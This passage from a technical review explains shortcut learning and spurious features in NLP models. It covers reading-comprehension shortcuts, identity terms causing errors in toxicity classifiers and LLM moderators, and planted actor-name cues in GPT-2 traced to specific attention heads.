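3. If the model still gives exactly the same answer, go back to step 1 with the shorter question. If the answer changes, put the word back and stop.

To find the shortest possible questions, they also tried several orders of deletion in parallel, choosing among the five least important words at each step. The table shows how the question about the Broncos changed. The model answered "Stanford University" every time.

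| Question | Probability of the answer's start and end |
|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 |

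When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to just "did", the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Reduced SQuAD questions averaged 2.3 words. People could no longer answer most of them, and their F1 fell from 80.6 on the original questions to 31.7.

The first deletion in the table is the most informative because "Broncos" had the lowest importance, even though it is the only word that identifies the team in the question. A question with one word missing still looks fairly normal, so unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain this result. The final fragments are weaker evidence because the model has to select some part of the passage whatever the question. Its answer to "did" therefore doesn't show that it relies on "did" in the complete question.

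Feng and colleagues attribute the high confidence to training, which rewards a model for being certain about normal questions and never teaches it to be uncertain about fragments. They therefore trained the model further to maximise

sum over normal questions of log f(y | x) + λ × sum over reduced questions of H(f(y | x̃))

Here f(y | x) is the probability of the right answer y, x̃ is a reduced question, λ sets the weight of the second term, and H is entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible answers. After this training, the average reduced question had 5.0 words, and the one about Tesla became "spend Astor money on?" People's F1 on the reduced questions rose to 51.6, and the model's accuracy on normal questions rose from 77.4% to 78.0%. The model may have learned to use more of the question, or only to recognise fragments, just as a model can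 learn to spot scrambled text without using word order in normal sentences.

### Which shortcuts models learn first

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made two versions of several thousand SQuAD questions. A model can answer the easy version with a shortcut, but it must recognise a paraphrase to answer the challenging version. They produced the paraphrases by machine-translating English into German, then Chinese, then back into English.

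One of their two datasets tests type matching. In the challenging version of one question, a model has to connect "named the most influential music girl" with "rated as the most powerful female musician" to choose Beyoncé over Lisa, who is also in the passage. The easy version leaves out the sentence about Lisa, so a model can answer by picking the only person mentioned. The other dataset tests word matching. Its easy passages contain both the original answer sentence and a paraphrase of it, while the challenging ones contain only the paraphrase.

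BERT learned the easy questions with less training. On the type-matching dataset, it reached an F1 of 90 on its training questions after 250 steps for the easy version and 350 for the challenging one. The researchers also blocked part of BERT's last layer to limit how much information could reach the output. BERT needed 96 of the layer's 768 units for an F1 of 91 on the easy questions, and 384 units for the challenging ones.

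When the training data contained both easy and challenging versions of questions, scores on the easy versions rose first. With 10% easy questions, the gap between BiDAF's scores on the two versions peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24, but with 90% easy questions it stayed wide. BiDAF's F1 on challenging questions was 69 when it trained only on challenging questions, but 55 when 90% of the training questions were easy.

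Lai and colleagues suggest that training first adopts whatever reduces the error on most questions with the least change to the model. Once a shortcut answers 90% of the questions, the few remaining errors do little to push the model toward learning anything harder. This fits the results, but some of the 14-point loss may have a simpler cause. The total number of training questions stayed the same, so a model trained on 90% easy questions had only a tenth as many examples that required a paraphrase as a model trained on none.

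Shinoda and colleagues compared the shortcuts by training BERT and RoBERTa on questions where every shortcut worked, then testing them on questions where only one did. For example, the answer might be in the first sentence of a passage where another sentence matches the question better and several phrases are of the right type. A high score on such questions suggests that the model has learned to use position.

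On SQuAD and on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, both models relied more on answer position than on word matching or type matching. They didn't rely on position alone, since they scored higher on questions where word or type matching worked than on questions where no shortcut did.

The multiple-choice experiments used RACE, which comes from exams, and ReClor, which tests logical reasoning. The researchers used the z-statistic to find words linked to the right options. The top word was "and" in RACE and "a" in ReClor. "Above", "b" and "c" also ranked high in RACE, probably because of options like "all of the above" and "both B and C". By the end of training, the models relied more on the top word than on the overlap between option and passage.

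Early in training, however, the models relied more on word overlap than on the word "and". Shinoda and colleagues suggest that this is because pretrained models can already compare words through attention, but need hundreds of steps to learn that "and" marks right answers in a particular dataset. The shortcut a model learns first is therefore not always the one it relies on most by the end of training.

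### Measuring how easy a shortcut is to learn

Shinoda and colleagues also measured how much each shortcut simplifies a dataset, using description length. They took questions on which only one shortcut worked and divided them into portions. A model trained on the earlier portions then predicted the answers in the next portion, and the researchers added up the cost of its predictions:

L = sum over questions of −log2 p(right answer | question, model trained on the earlier portions)

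A right answer that the model gives a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit to the total, and one with a probability of 1/16 adds 4 bits. For the first portion, the model treats all answers as equally likely. If a dataset is easy to learn, the model soon gives the right answers high probabilities and the total stays low. The table gives the totals in thousands of bits. Totals can be compared only within a dataset, because the datasets differ in size.

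| Dataset | Shortcut that works | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| SQuAD | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| Natural Questions | Answer position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Natural Questions | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Natural Questions | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Top word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RACE | Word overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
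| ReClor | Top word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ReClor | Word overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The difference is clearest for RACE. Guessing among four options takes 2 bits per question. With 3,000 questions, BERT needs 1.39 bits per question when word overlap identifies the answer and 0.17 when the top word does. The preference for answer position is clear on Natural Questions but doubtful on SQuAD. On SQuAD, BERT's figures for position and word matching are so close that the difference could be due to chance, and RoBERTa learned word matching more easily.

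The researchers also plotted how small changes to a model's weights affect its training error. Models that used the preferred shortcuts tended to lie in wider and deeper valleys, which training may be more likely to reach. But each plot covers only two random directions out of more than 100 million, so the plots illustrate the preference more than they explain it.

### How many counterexamples a model needs

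A natural remedy is to add training questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 SQuAD questions or 4,000 RACE questions and varied the share of these counterexamples from 0 to 100%. They looked for the share at which BERT scored equally well on questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails.

| Shortcut | Share of counterexamples needed for equal scores |
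|---|---|
| Answer position | 70% |
| Top word in the options | 80% |
| Word overlap between option and passage | 90% |
| Word matching | Scores stayed unequal at almost every share |
| Type matching | Scores stayed unequal at almost every share |

The shortcuts that BERT learned most easily needed the fewest counterexamples. Even so, the required shares of counterexamples are high, and exceeding them lowered accuracy on questions where the shortcut works. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that word matching and type matching require changing not only the mix of questions but also the training method, for example with the product-of-experts approach used for inference.

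This conclusion assumes that equal scores are the right target. Questions that repeat the passage's wording, or that have only one candidate answer of the right type, are easier for careful readers too. A model that used neither shortcut might still score higher on such questions, so the remaining gap for word and type matching is weak evidence that the model being tested still relies on these shortcuts. Answer position is a fairer test, because there is less reason for an answer in the first sentence to be easier to understand.

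### Whether other test sets reveal shortcuts

Developers often check a model on out-of-distribution data and assume that a good score rules out shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on ten models trained on SQuAD, five of them among the most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face.

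They ranked the models by accuracy on each of several test sets, and then by their reliance on five shortcuts. These included choosing an answer close to words from the question and choosing the first phrase of the expected type. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can answer and those it can't, and calculated how much lower accuracy was on the second group, as a percentage.

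They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that ranking the models from most to least accurate gives the same order as ranking them from least to most reliant on shortcuts, and a τ of 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The table also shows how much RoBERTa-large relied on the shortcuts after training on each dataset instead of SQuAD.

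| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Loss of accuracy when shortcuts fail, after training on the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | over 0.8 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA (questions written to defeat models) | over 0.7 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA (quiz questions with search results) | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

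If there are no ties, a τ of 0.70 means that two rankings agree on 85% of pairs. For Natural Questions, they agree on about 55%, barely above chance. Scores on this popular dataset were therefore a worse guide to shortcut reliance than scores on ordinary SQuAD questions. The top model on NewsQA or Natural Questions could rely on shortcuts 23% more, on average, than the least reliant model. With only ten models, small differences between these correlations mean little, but the difference between 0.09 and 0.70 is large.

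A test set may not reveal a shortcut if the shortcut also works on its questions. The model trained on TriviaQA relied on the five shortcuts about five times as much as the one trained on SQuAD, so the shortcuts must often work on TriviaQA's questions. Unfamiliarity with SQuAD's questions can't be the main cause of this difference, because the models trained on NewsQA and Natural Questions lost only about 3%.

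Yet TriviaQA was also the best test set for revealing reliance on shortcuts, so a dataset that is bad for training can still be good for testing. Štefánik and colleagues found no general explanation for this. They suspect SearchQA and Natural Questions are poor tests because they may mainly measure whether a model can cope with their unusual formats, which have markers between search results or references within the text.

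### Newer models and attempted repairs

Larger models haven't eliminated the problem. In 2024, Llama 3 models with 8 to 405 billion weights did substantially worse on adversarial versions of SQuAD, including Jia and Liang's distractors, than on the original questions. They showed no such drop on PAWS, the paraphrase test with swapped words, so a model can resist one kind of word-matching error and still make another.

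Distractors matter in practice because many systems search for documents and pass them to a language model, and some of those documents are irrelevant or wrong. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) added misleading passages to medical exam questions from the dataset MedQA. Accuracy fell from 35.1% to 24.6% with adversarial passages and to 22.8% with passages that conflicted with the right answer. Unlike Jia and Liang's distractors, the conflicting passages contradict the right answer, so even a careful reader may not know which passage to believe. The drop to 22.8% therefore isn't necessarily a sign of word matching.

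*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that distractors also mislead models trained to reason step by step. It proposes a training set called NoisyInstruct, which combines questions with random documents, random chats or deliberately confusing passages, and sometimes a helpful hint. This variety should make it harder for a model to learn a narrow rule such as ignoring the last sentence.

*Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (Tran and Kretchmar, 2024) traces part of the weakness to datasets that include unanswerable questions. In SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote questions that look answerable but aren't, and the model should give an empty answer to them. Models trained on this data learn to treat a near match between passage and question as a sign that no answer exists. They tend to give an empty answer when a distractor contradicts the question, even if the passage also contains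 the real answer.

Tran and Kretchmar also suspected that models learn to expect at most one answer per question. They added a second, artificial answer to about 20% of the answerable training questions, and changed the training loss so that the model no longer treated "no answer" as a position in the text. Distractors lowered the average F1 of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT by 40.7 points before these changes and by 13.2 points after them. Most of this improvement came from the second answers. The overall score on SQuAD 2.0 stayed the same, but F1 fell from 83.3 to 78.4 on answerable questions and rose from 76.1 to 81.1 on unanswerable ones.

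*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, January 2026), a student project, reports almost eliminating the drop in accuracy that distractors cause in ELECTRA-base, a model of about BERT's size. After ordinary training, the model gave exactly the right answer to 85.5% of SQuAD questions and 68.9% of questions with distractors. Training it on a mix of 80% ordinary questions and 20% questions with distractors raised the scores to 90.0% and 88.4%. Adding a loss that rewards the model for ranking the right name or date above others of the same type raised them to 90.7% and 89.9%, leaving a gap of 0.8 points, compared with 16.6 after ordinary training.

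These figures probably overstate the improvement. Jia and Liang made their distractor examples from SQuAD's development set, which was also the ordinary test set here, so the model may have seen some of the test questions during training. That could explain why its score on ordinary questions also rose, by 5 points. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also tested the model only on the kind of distractor used in training. BiDAF did well when tested this way in 2017, but failed once Jia and Liang varied the distractors.

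## Toxicity detection: names of groups as triggers

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments, which they remove or send to a moderator. Abusive comments tend to name the group they attack, so a classifier trained on them can learn to treat "gay" or "Muslim" as a sign of abuse. This spurious feature makes the classifier flag harmless comments that mention gay people or Muslims, which harms the people it is meant to protect.

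### How a group's name becomes a trigger

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, describe a classifier that gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the test comments were toxic. If the share was similar in the training data, then

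P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A comment containing "gay" was therefore toxic 58% of the time, six times the average rate. The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer", 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "muslim" and 6% for "heterosexual". Toxic comments also tended to be short, so a harmless sentence like "I am a gay man" shared two features with toxic comments, its length and the word "gay".

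To measure the effect, the researchers put 51 identity terms into sentence templates, such as "[group] people are just like everyone else" and "I hate all [group]". This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then compared the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags, for each term t with the overall rate:

difference = sum over terms of |FPR − FPR_t|

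The researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, until texts containing each affected term were toxic no more often than the average comment of the same length. This lowered the difference from 74.1 to 52.9, while adding the same number of random passages raised it to 77.7. One term can contribute at most 1, so these totals must combine the ten models trained for each condition. On that basis, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to 10, so most of the bias remained. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

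### Negated, quoted and reclaimed words

Templates like these test whether a group's name is enough to trigger a false alarm. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a broader test for hate speech, which they define as abuse aimed at people for belonging to a protected group. They interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Several worried about counter speech, and one explained that when people quote a hateful remark to criticise it, "that will get picked up by the system".

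HateCheck has 3,728 short test cases in 29 categories. The 11 non-hateful categories contain sentences that resemble hateful ones, often as counterfactual edits, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". The table shows accuracy in percent for two BERT models, fine-tuned on different collections of tweets, and for Perspective, a widely used commercial classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Guessing would get 50%.

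| Non-hateful test | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing that attacks nobody | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Neutral mention of a group ("I live with two Muslims") | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Praise of a group ("I love immigrants") | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
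| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |

All three handled swearing almost perfectly, so they weren't simply flagging every rude word. The first BERT model reacted to group names even in neutral sentences. Perspective mostly left neutral mentions unflagged, but it flagged nearly every sentence that combined a group with a hateful phrase, even when "no" reversed the meaning. Sentiment classifiers make the same mistake with "not superb", but in toxicity detection it silences people who object to abuse.

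Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify because the same word can be friendly from a member of the group and offensive from an outsider, and the text alone may not show who wrote it. Röttger and colleagues kept only cases on which at least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label, so their examples should be clearer than many real ones.

A group's name can also make a classifier miss abuse. The first BERT model correctly labelled only 34.9% of the 421 template sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% of the same sentences about each of the six other groups. Since 325 of the 421 are hateful, it caught at most 45% of the hateful ones. The word "women" may be too common in ordinary tweets to have become a trigger.

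### CivilComments and worst-group accuracy

The main benchmark for this problem uses real comments from Civil Comments, a comment platform that closed in 2017 and published its archive. Ten or more people rated each comment, and about 8% of the comments are toxic, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) added crowdworkers' labels for the identities that comments mention.

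*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that test models on unfamiliar data, includes about 450,000 of these comments. It covers eight identities and splits the comments that mention each one into toxic and non-toxic, which makes 16 groups. A comment can belong to several groups or to none. The table shows results for five of the identities. The model is a version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and its average accuracy on all test comments was 90.2%.

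| Comments that mention | Non-toxic comments | Accuracy on them | Toxic comments | Accuracy on them | Share that is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 12,101 | 92.6% | 1,260 | 69.2% | 9% |
| Muslims | 5,355 | 80.7% | 1,627 | 72.1% | 23% |
| LGBTQ people | 3,210 | 76.0% | 1,216 | 73.7% | 27% |
| White people | 5,723 | 73.4% | 2,246 | 78.8% | 28% |
| Black people | 3,335 | 72.2% | 1,537 | 79.6% | 32% |

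Of the 16 groups, the classifier is least accurate on toxic comments that mention Christians. Its accuracy on them, 69.2%, is the worst-group accuracy. The group contains 0.9% of the 133,782 test comments, so even if the classifier mislabelled every comment in the group, average accuracy would fall only from 90.2% to 89.5%.

When comments about a group are more often toxic, the classifier flags more harmless comments about that group and misses less abuse. We would expect this from a classifier that counts a group's name as evidence of toxicity. It isn't proof, because comments about race may also be harder to judge, and *WILDS* points out that annotators may disagree about them more often.

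A single worst-group score doesn't show which kind of error caused it. After ordinary training, DistilBERT averaged 92.2% but scored 56.0% on its worst group. It did badly mainly on toxic comments, such as those that mention smaller religions (57.4%), so its main error was missing abuse. For a different model in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the worst group was non-toxic comments that mention Black people, at 44.0%, so the model flagged more than half of them as toxic.

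### Group-robust training

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group has little influence on it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead minimises the error of the worst group:

minimise over models: the largest average loss L_g of any group g

Training works as follows:

1. Divide the training comments into groups, for example by label and by whether they mention Black people. Give each group g a weight q_g, with all weights equal at the start.
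2. Measure the average loss L_g in each group on a batch of comments.
3. Multiply each weight by exp(η L_g), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Update the model to reduce the weighted loss, then repeat from step 2.

Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 and losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With η = 0.5, the weights become 0.40 and 0.60, so the second group's loss counts for more in the next update.

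On CivilComments, Group DRO with the four groups in step 1 raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. Training on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, with no information about identities, raised it to 69.2%, so most of the improvement seems to come from correcting the shortage of toxic comments. Using mentions of Black people to form groups raised accuracy slightly on those groups but lowered it on others, such as non-toxic comments about LGBTQ people.

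### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO needs identity labels for the whole training set and has to train the entire network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose a cheaper method called deep feature reweighting. They argue that an ordinary network already learns the features it needs but gives too much weight to spurious ones in its last layer. For a toxicity classifier, this layer computes

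P(toxic) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of numbers that represents the comment, w contains one weight for each number, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. The method has four steps:

1. Train the whole classifier in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Take a smaller set of comments with group labels. Keep all the comments in the smallest group and draw an equal number at random from every other group. On CivilComments, where groups overlap, a comment counts towards the smallest group that contains it.
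3. Discard w and b, and freeze the rest of the network so that h stays the same for every comment.
4. Learn new values for w and b from the balanced set, with a penalty on large weights. Repeat this with ten random balanced sets and average the results.

If a group's name is equally common in toxic and non-toxic comments in the balanced set, giving the name weight does little to help the new layer classify them. For BERT on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, about the same as with Group DRO, but average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%, which would mean about 6,500 more errors on the test set. Most of these extra errors are probably false alarms, because training on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments makes a classifier more likely to label a comment toxic.

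The method can't recover information that the network has discarded. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that important features sometimes disappear before the last layer, and that using features from every layer improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. The Amazon review experiment with "book" and "movie" also suggested that fine-tuning can distort the representations themselves.

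### Finding the groups without human labels

Last-layer retraining still needs people to mark which identities a comment mentions. Ravuru and Srivastava replaced these labels with the output of UNMASK, their automatic search for surface patterns. On CivilComments, UNMASK selected ten patterns, and the six that contained identity words covered every identity in the benchmark except male and female. Removing the patterns shifted the predictions of both BERT and RoBERTa.

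The other patterns included derogatory language, interjections and frequent use of "you". Derogatory language is real evidence of toxicity, just as "superb" is real evidence of a positive review, so UNMASK doesn't separate spurious features from legitimate ones here.

For each pattern, the researchers divided the examples into four groups, by label and by whether the pattern was present, then made the groups equal in size and retrained the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Both results are comparable to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with human labels. BERT's average accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

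To test whether such an elaborate search was necessary, Ravuru and Srivastava also ranked single words by their association with a label. The top ten were all insults, and none named an identity. Insults are almost always toxic, while a word like "Muslim" occurs mostly in harmless comments, so it ranks low even if it causes many false alarms. The table compares the patterns when the researchers used them to retrain BERT's last layer.

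| Patterns used to form the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Top ten single words | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| Single words that passed UNMASK's statistical checks | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| UNMASK's patterns | 71.8% | 91.0% |

Single words alone accounted for 9.2 of the 12.9 points gained. Balancing groups by label also balances toxic and non-toxic comments, which by itself brought DistilBERT to 69.2%. The identity patterns therefore probably contributed closer to the remaining 3.7 points.

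RoBERTa's low starting point is surprising because it relied less than BERT on the shortcuts in natural language inference. Its worst-group accuracy was 9 points higher than BERT's on MNLI but 3 points lower on CivilComments. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that models may learn more of the association between identities and toxicity from stronger pretraining.

The worst-group score is weak evidence for this explanation. BERT's worst group after ordinary training was toxic comments that mention Christians, so its low score came from failing to flag toxic comments. If RoBERTa's low score had the same cause, a stronger association between identity and toxicity would have raised it. The results do show that better pretraining doesn't remove the problem, although it partly did for word overlap.

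### False alarms and missed abuse

Making a classifier less sensitive to a group's name can also make it miss abuse of that group. Suppose a classifier flags any comment that scores above 0, and the word "Muslim" adds 1 to the score. A harmless comment about a Muslim holiday gets −0.5 from its other words, for a total of 0.5. A veiled insult that also contains the word gets −0.3 from its other words, for a total of 0.7. The classifier flags both, and only the first is a mistake. If "Muslim" no longer adds anything, both scores fall below 0, so the classifier stops flagging the harmless comment but also misses the insult.

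Ravuru and Srivastava found this pattern when they used product-of-experts training, which makes a model depend less on known cues. BERT models trained with UNMASK's patterns were more accurate on non-toxic comments than the average of three simpler ways of finding patterns. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 6.1 points across all eight identities and were largest for comments that mention Black or LGBTQ people. On toxic comments, the UNMASK models were less accurate for all eight identities, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. Averaged over the 16 combinations of identity and toxicity, the methods differed by less than 0.6 points, so using UNMASK's patterns mostly exchanged errors on non-toxic comments for errors on toxic ones.

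Dixon and colleagues report that their added passages didn't introduce a bias towards missing abuse. But their measure compares the share of missed abuse between terms, so it would not detect a rise that affected all terms equally. Their classifiers became slightly better at ranking toxic template sentences above harmless ones, which suggests that the added passages did more than trade false alarms for missed abuse.

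Which error is worse depends on how a website uses the classifier. If it deletes flagged comments automatically, false alarms make it hard to discuss being gay or Muslim at all. If a moderator reads every flagged comment before deciding, a false alarm does less harm and a missed threat may matter more. Worst-group accuracy counts both errors equally, so it can't be used to decide which is worse. Reducing both errors at once requires a classifier that uses more information from the rest of the comment.

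### Large language models as moderators

Large language models prompted to classify text make fewer of these errors, but the improvement is uneven. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran HateCheck on three open models, with several definitions of hate speech in the prompt. Llama 3 mislabelled 8% of neutral mentions of a group and 37% of negated hate, far fewer than the classifiers of 2020. But it flagged as hateful 94% of sentences that quote hate to condemn it and 71% of reclaimed slurs. Mistral and Flan-T5 flagged 77% and 85% of the quotations.

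Newer models have largely overcome this weakness in English. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models from Chinese companies in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their accuracy, averaged over hateful and non-hateful cases, was 95% to 97%, compared with 69% for Perspective in 2020. MiniMax flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it (16%), while Perspective had flagged 84%. However, HateCheck has been public for years, so the models may have been trained on its sentences. Its cases also average only nine words and have clear labels, unlike much of what moderators read.

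GLM still flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful sentences about Black people, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of these 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. The difference shrank to 3.6 points on sentences that differed only in the group's name.

The clearest remaining effect of a group's name is on missed abuse. Wang and Song took the 325 hateful templates that exist for all seven groups and calculated each group's excess error:

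excess = average over templates of (error for this group − mean error for the other six)

Comparing the same statement about different groups is a counterfactual edit, since only the group's name changes. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" personal dislike of one individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. The 2020 BERT model had the same weakness to a much greater degree.

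The models' labels may be justified in some of these cases. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity, so a threat against "that trans person" is better evidence that identity is the motive. This argument is less convincing for "I have so much disdain for these women", which Hy4 and DeepSeek also failed to label as hate speech.

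A clearer instruction didn't solve the problem. When the researchers added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, Hy4's excess error for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. Its excess error for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition mentions national origin but not immigrants. Hy4's explanations cited this omission as the reason for letting hateful statements pass. The exact wording of a moderation policy can therefore increase a model's errors for a particular group.

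Sending uncertain cases to human moderators would catch only some of these errors. MiniMax's reported confidence was at least 0.9 for 84% of its mistakes, although GLM's and DeepSeek's confidence predicted much better whether their answers were correct.

Results in English are also weak evidence about other languages. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies tests like HateCheck's to Southeast Asian languages, including Thai and Tagalog. In one set of its cases, OpenAI's o3 recognised 88% of the statements that demean a group indirectly, and a DeepSeek model only 38%.

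## Planted tokens: how fine-tuning picks up a single cue

In real comments, the word "Muslim" appears alongside abuse for several reasons, so nobody can say exactly how much of its effect on a classifier's predictions is a mistake. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting a word that is irrelevant to the task into training texts with one label, then testing the classifier on texts where the word points to the wrong label. They know the word is spurious because they put it there, and they can vary how often it appears and how reliably it predicts the label. Bastings and colleagues used planted tokens to check attribution methods, but their tokens determined the label completely, which is rare in real data.

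### Actors' names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a rarer cue. They found actors' names in IMDB reviews, cut each review to two sentences, and replaced some of the names. In one version, they arbitrarily assigned Tom Hanks to positive reviews and Nicolas Cage to negative ones. Each name appeared in about 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, or 0.3%. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on these reviews and tested it on about 10,000 others, using three versions of each, one with the original actor's name and one with each planted name. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over four models with different pairs of actors.

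| Test reviews | Actor linked to positive reviews | Original actor | Actor linked to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. The score of 77% on the original reviews gives no hint of this.

When each name appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the models correctly labelled only 1% to 7% of negative reviews containing the wrong actor's name. At 0.1%, or 24 reviews, the effect depended on the actors. The misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 15 points for two of the four pairs and by less than one point for the other two. At the same frequency, even a name that matched its label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points.

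### Attention heads that react to the name

To find out how the name affects the prediction, Eshuijs and colleagues replaced parts of the model's processing one at a time:

1. They ran the model on a review with the planted name.
2. They ran it on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender, and saved the output of every component.
3. They ran the first review again, but swapped in one component's saved output. If this changed the gap between the two labels' scores, that component helped to carry the name's effect.

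The most important components were a few attention heads, which the researchers call label heads, in the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers. These heads give the planted name a high weight and pass the last token information that favours one label. The model makes its prediction at that token. The label heads depend mostly on an early part of the network that processes each token separately and seems to retrieve what the model has learned about the name. Transferring only this path from a review with the planted name to one with a random name reproduced 57% of the effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so some of the effect comes through other paths.

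The researchers describe this as a decision that the model makes before it has processed the whole text. In GPT-2, a name's vector can draw only on earlier words, so in a review that says "starring Morgan Freeman but I dozed off immediately", the vector for "Freeman" contains no information from the words after it. This decision isn't final, because the label heads pass it on at the last token, where other heads can still add evidence from the rest of the review.

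Head-based Token Attribution (HTA) uses the label heads to trace a prediction back to a word. It first selects the heads that most affect the gap between the labels' scores, then gives each token i the score

HTA_i = sum over selected heads of a_i × d_i

Here a_i is the weight the head gives the token, and d_i is how much the token's information would shift the gap if the head passed on all of it. Suppose a head gives "Cage" a weight of 0.5, and the name's information would shift the gap by 4 towards "negative". The name then scores 0.5 × 4 = 2 towards "negative". If "superb" would shift the gap by 3 towards "positive" but has a weight of only 0.1, it scores 0.3 towards "positive".

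HTA separated planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did. It did about as well as LIME, which repeatedly removes random words and fits a simple model to the results, but it left a wider gap between the two groups of scores and needed only one run of the model. It also found cues that nobody had planted, such as the rating "4/10". However, a high score shows only where the model holds information about the label, so HTA will highlight a full stop if the model stores a clause's meaning there.

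Switching off the selected heads removed most of the name's effect. The table gives accuracy in percent for one of the models.

| Test reviews | Heads on | Heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, original actor | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Positive, misleading actor | 62.9 | 81.4 |
| Negative, original actor | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Negative, misleading actor | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The average drop in accuracy from a misleading name shrank from 30 points to 6, and accuracy with the original names barely changed. In negative reviews, however, the misleading name still lowered accuracy by 11 points.

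This remedy may work less well on weaker cues. When the planted names were rarer, more components were involved, and the most important head hardly distinguished them from random names. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for an image model. Switching off the three heads that focused most on annotation marks in chest X-rays changed predictions for images without the marks at least as often as for images with them. The paper concludes that other components also carry the cue, but the model may not have depended on the marks.

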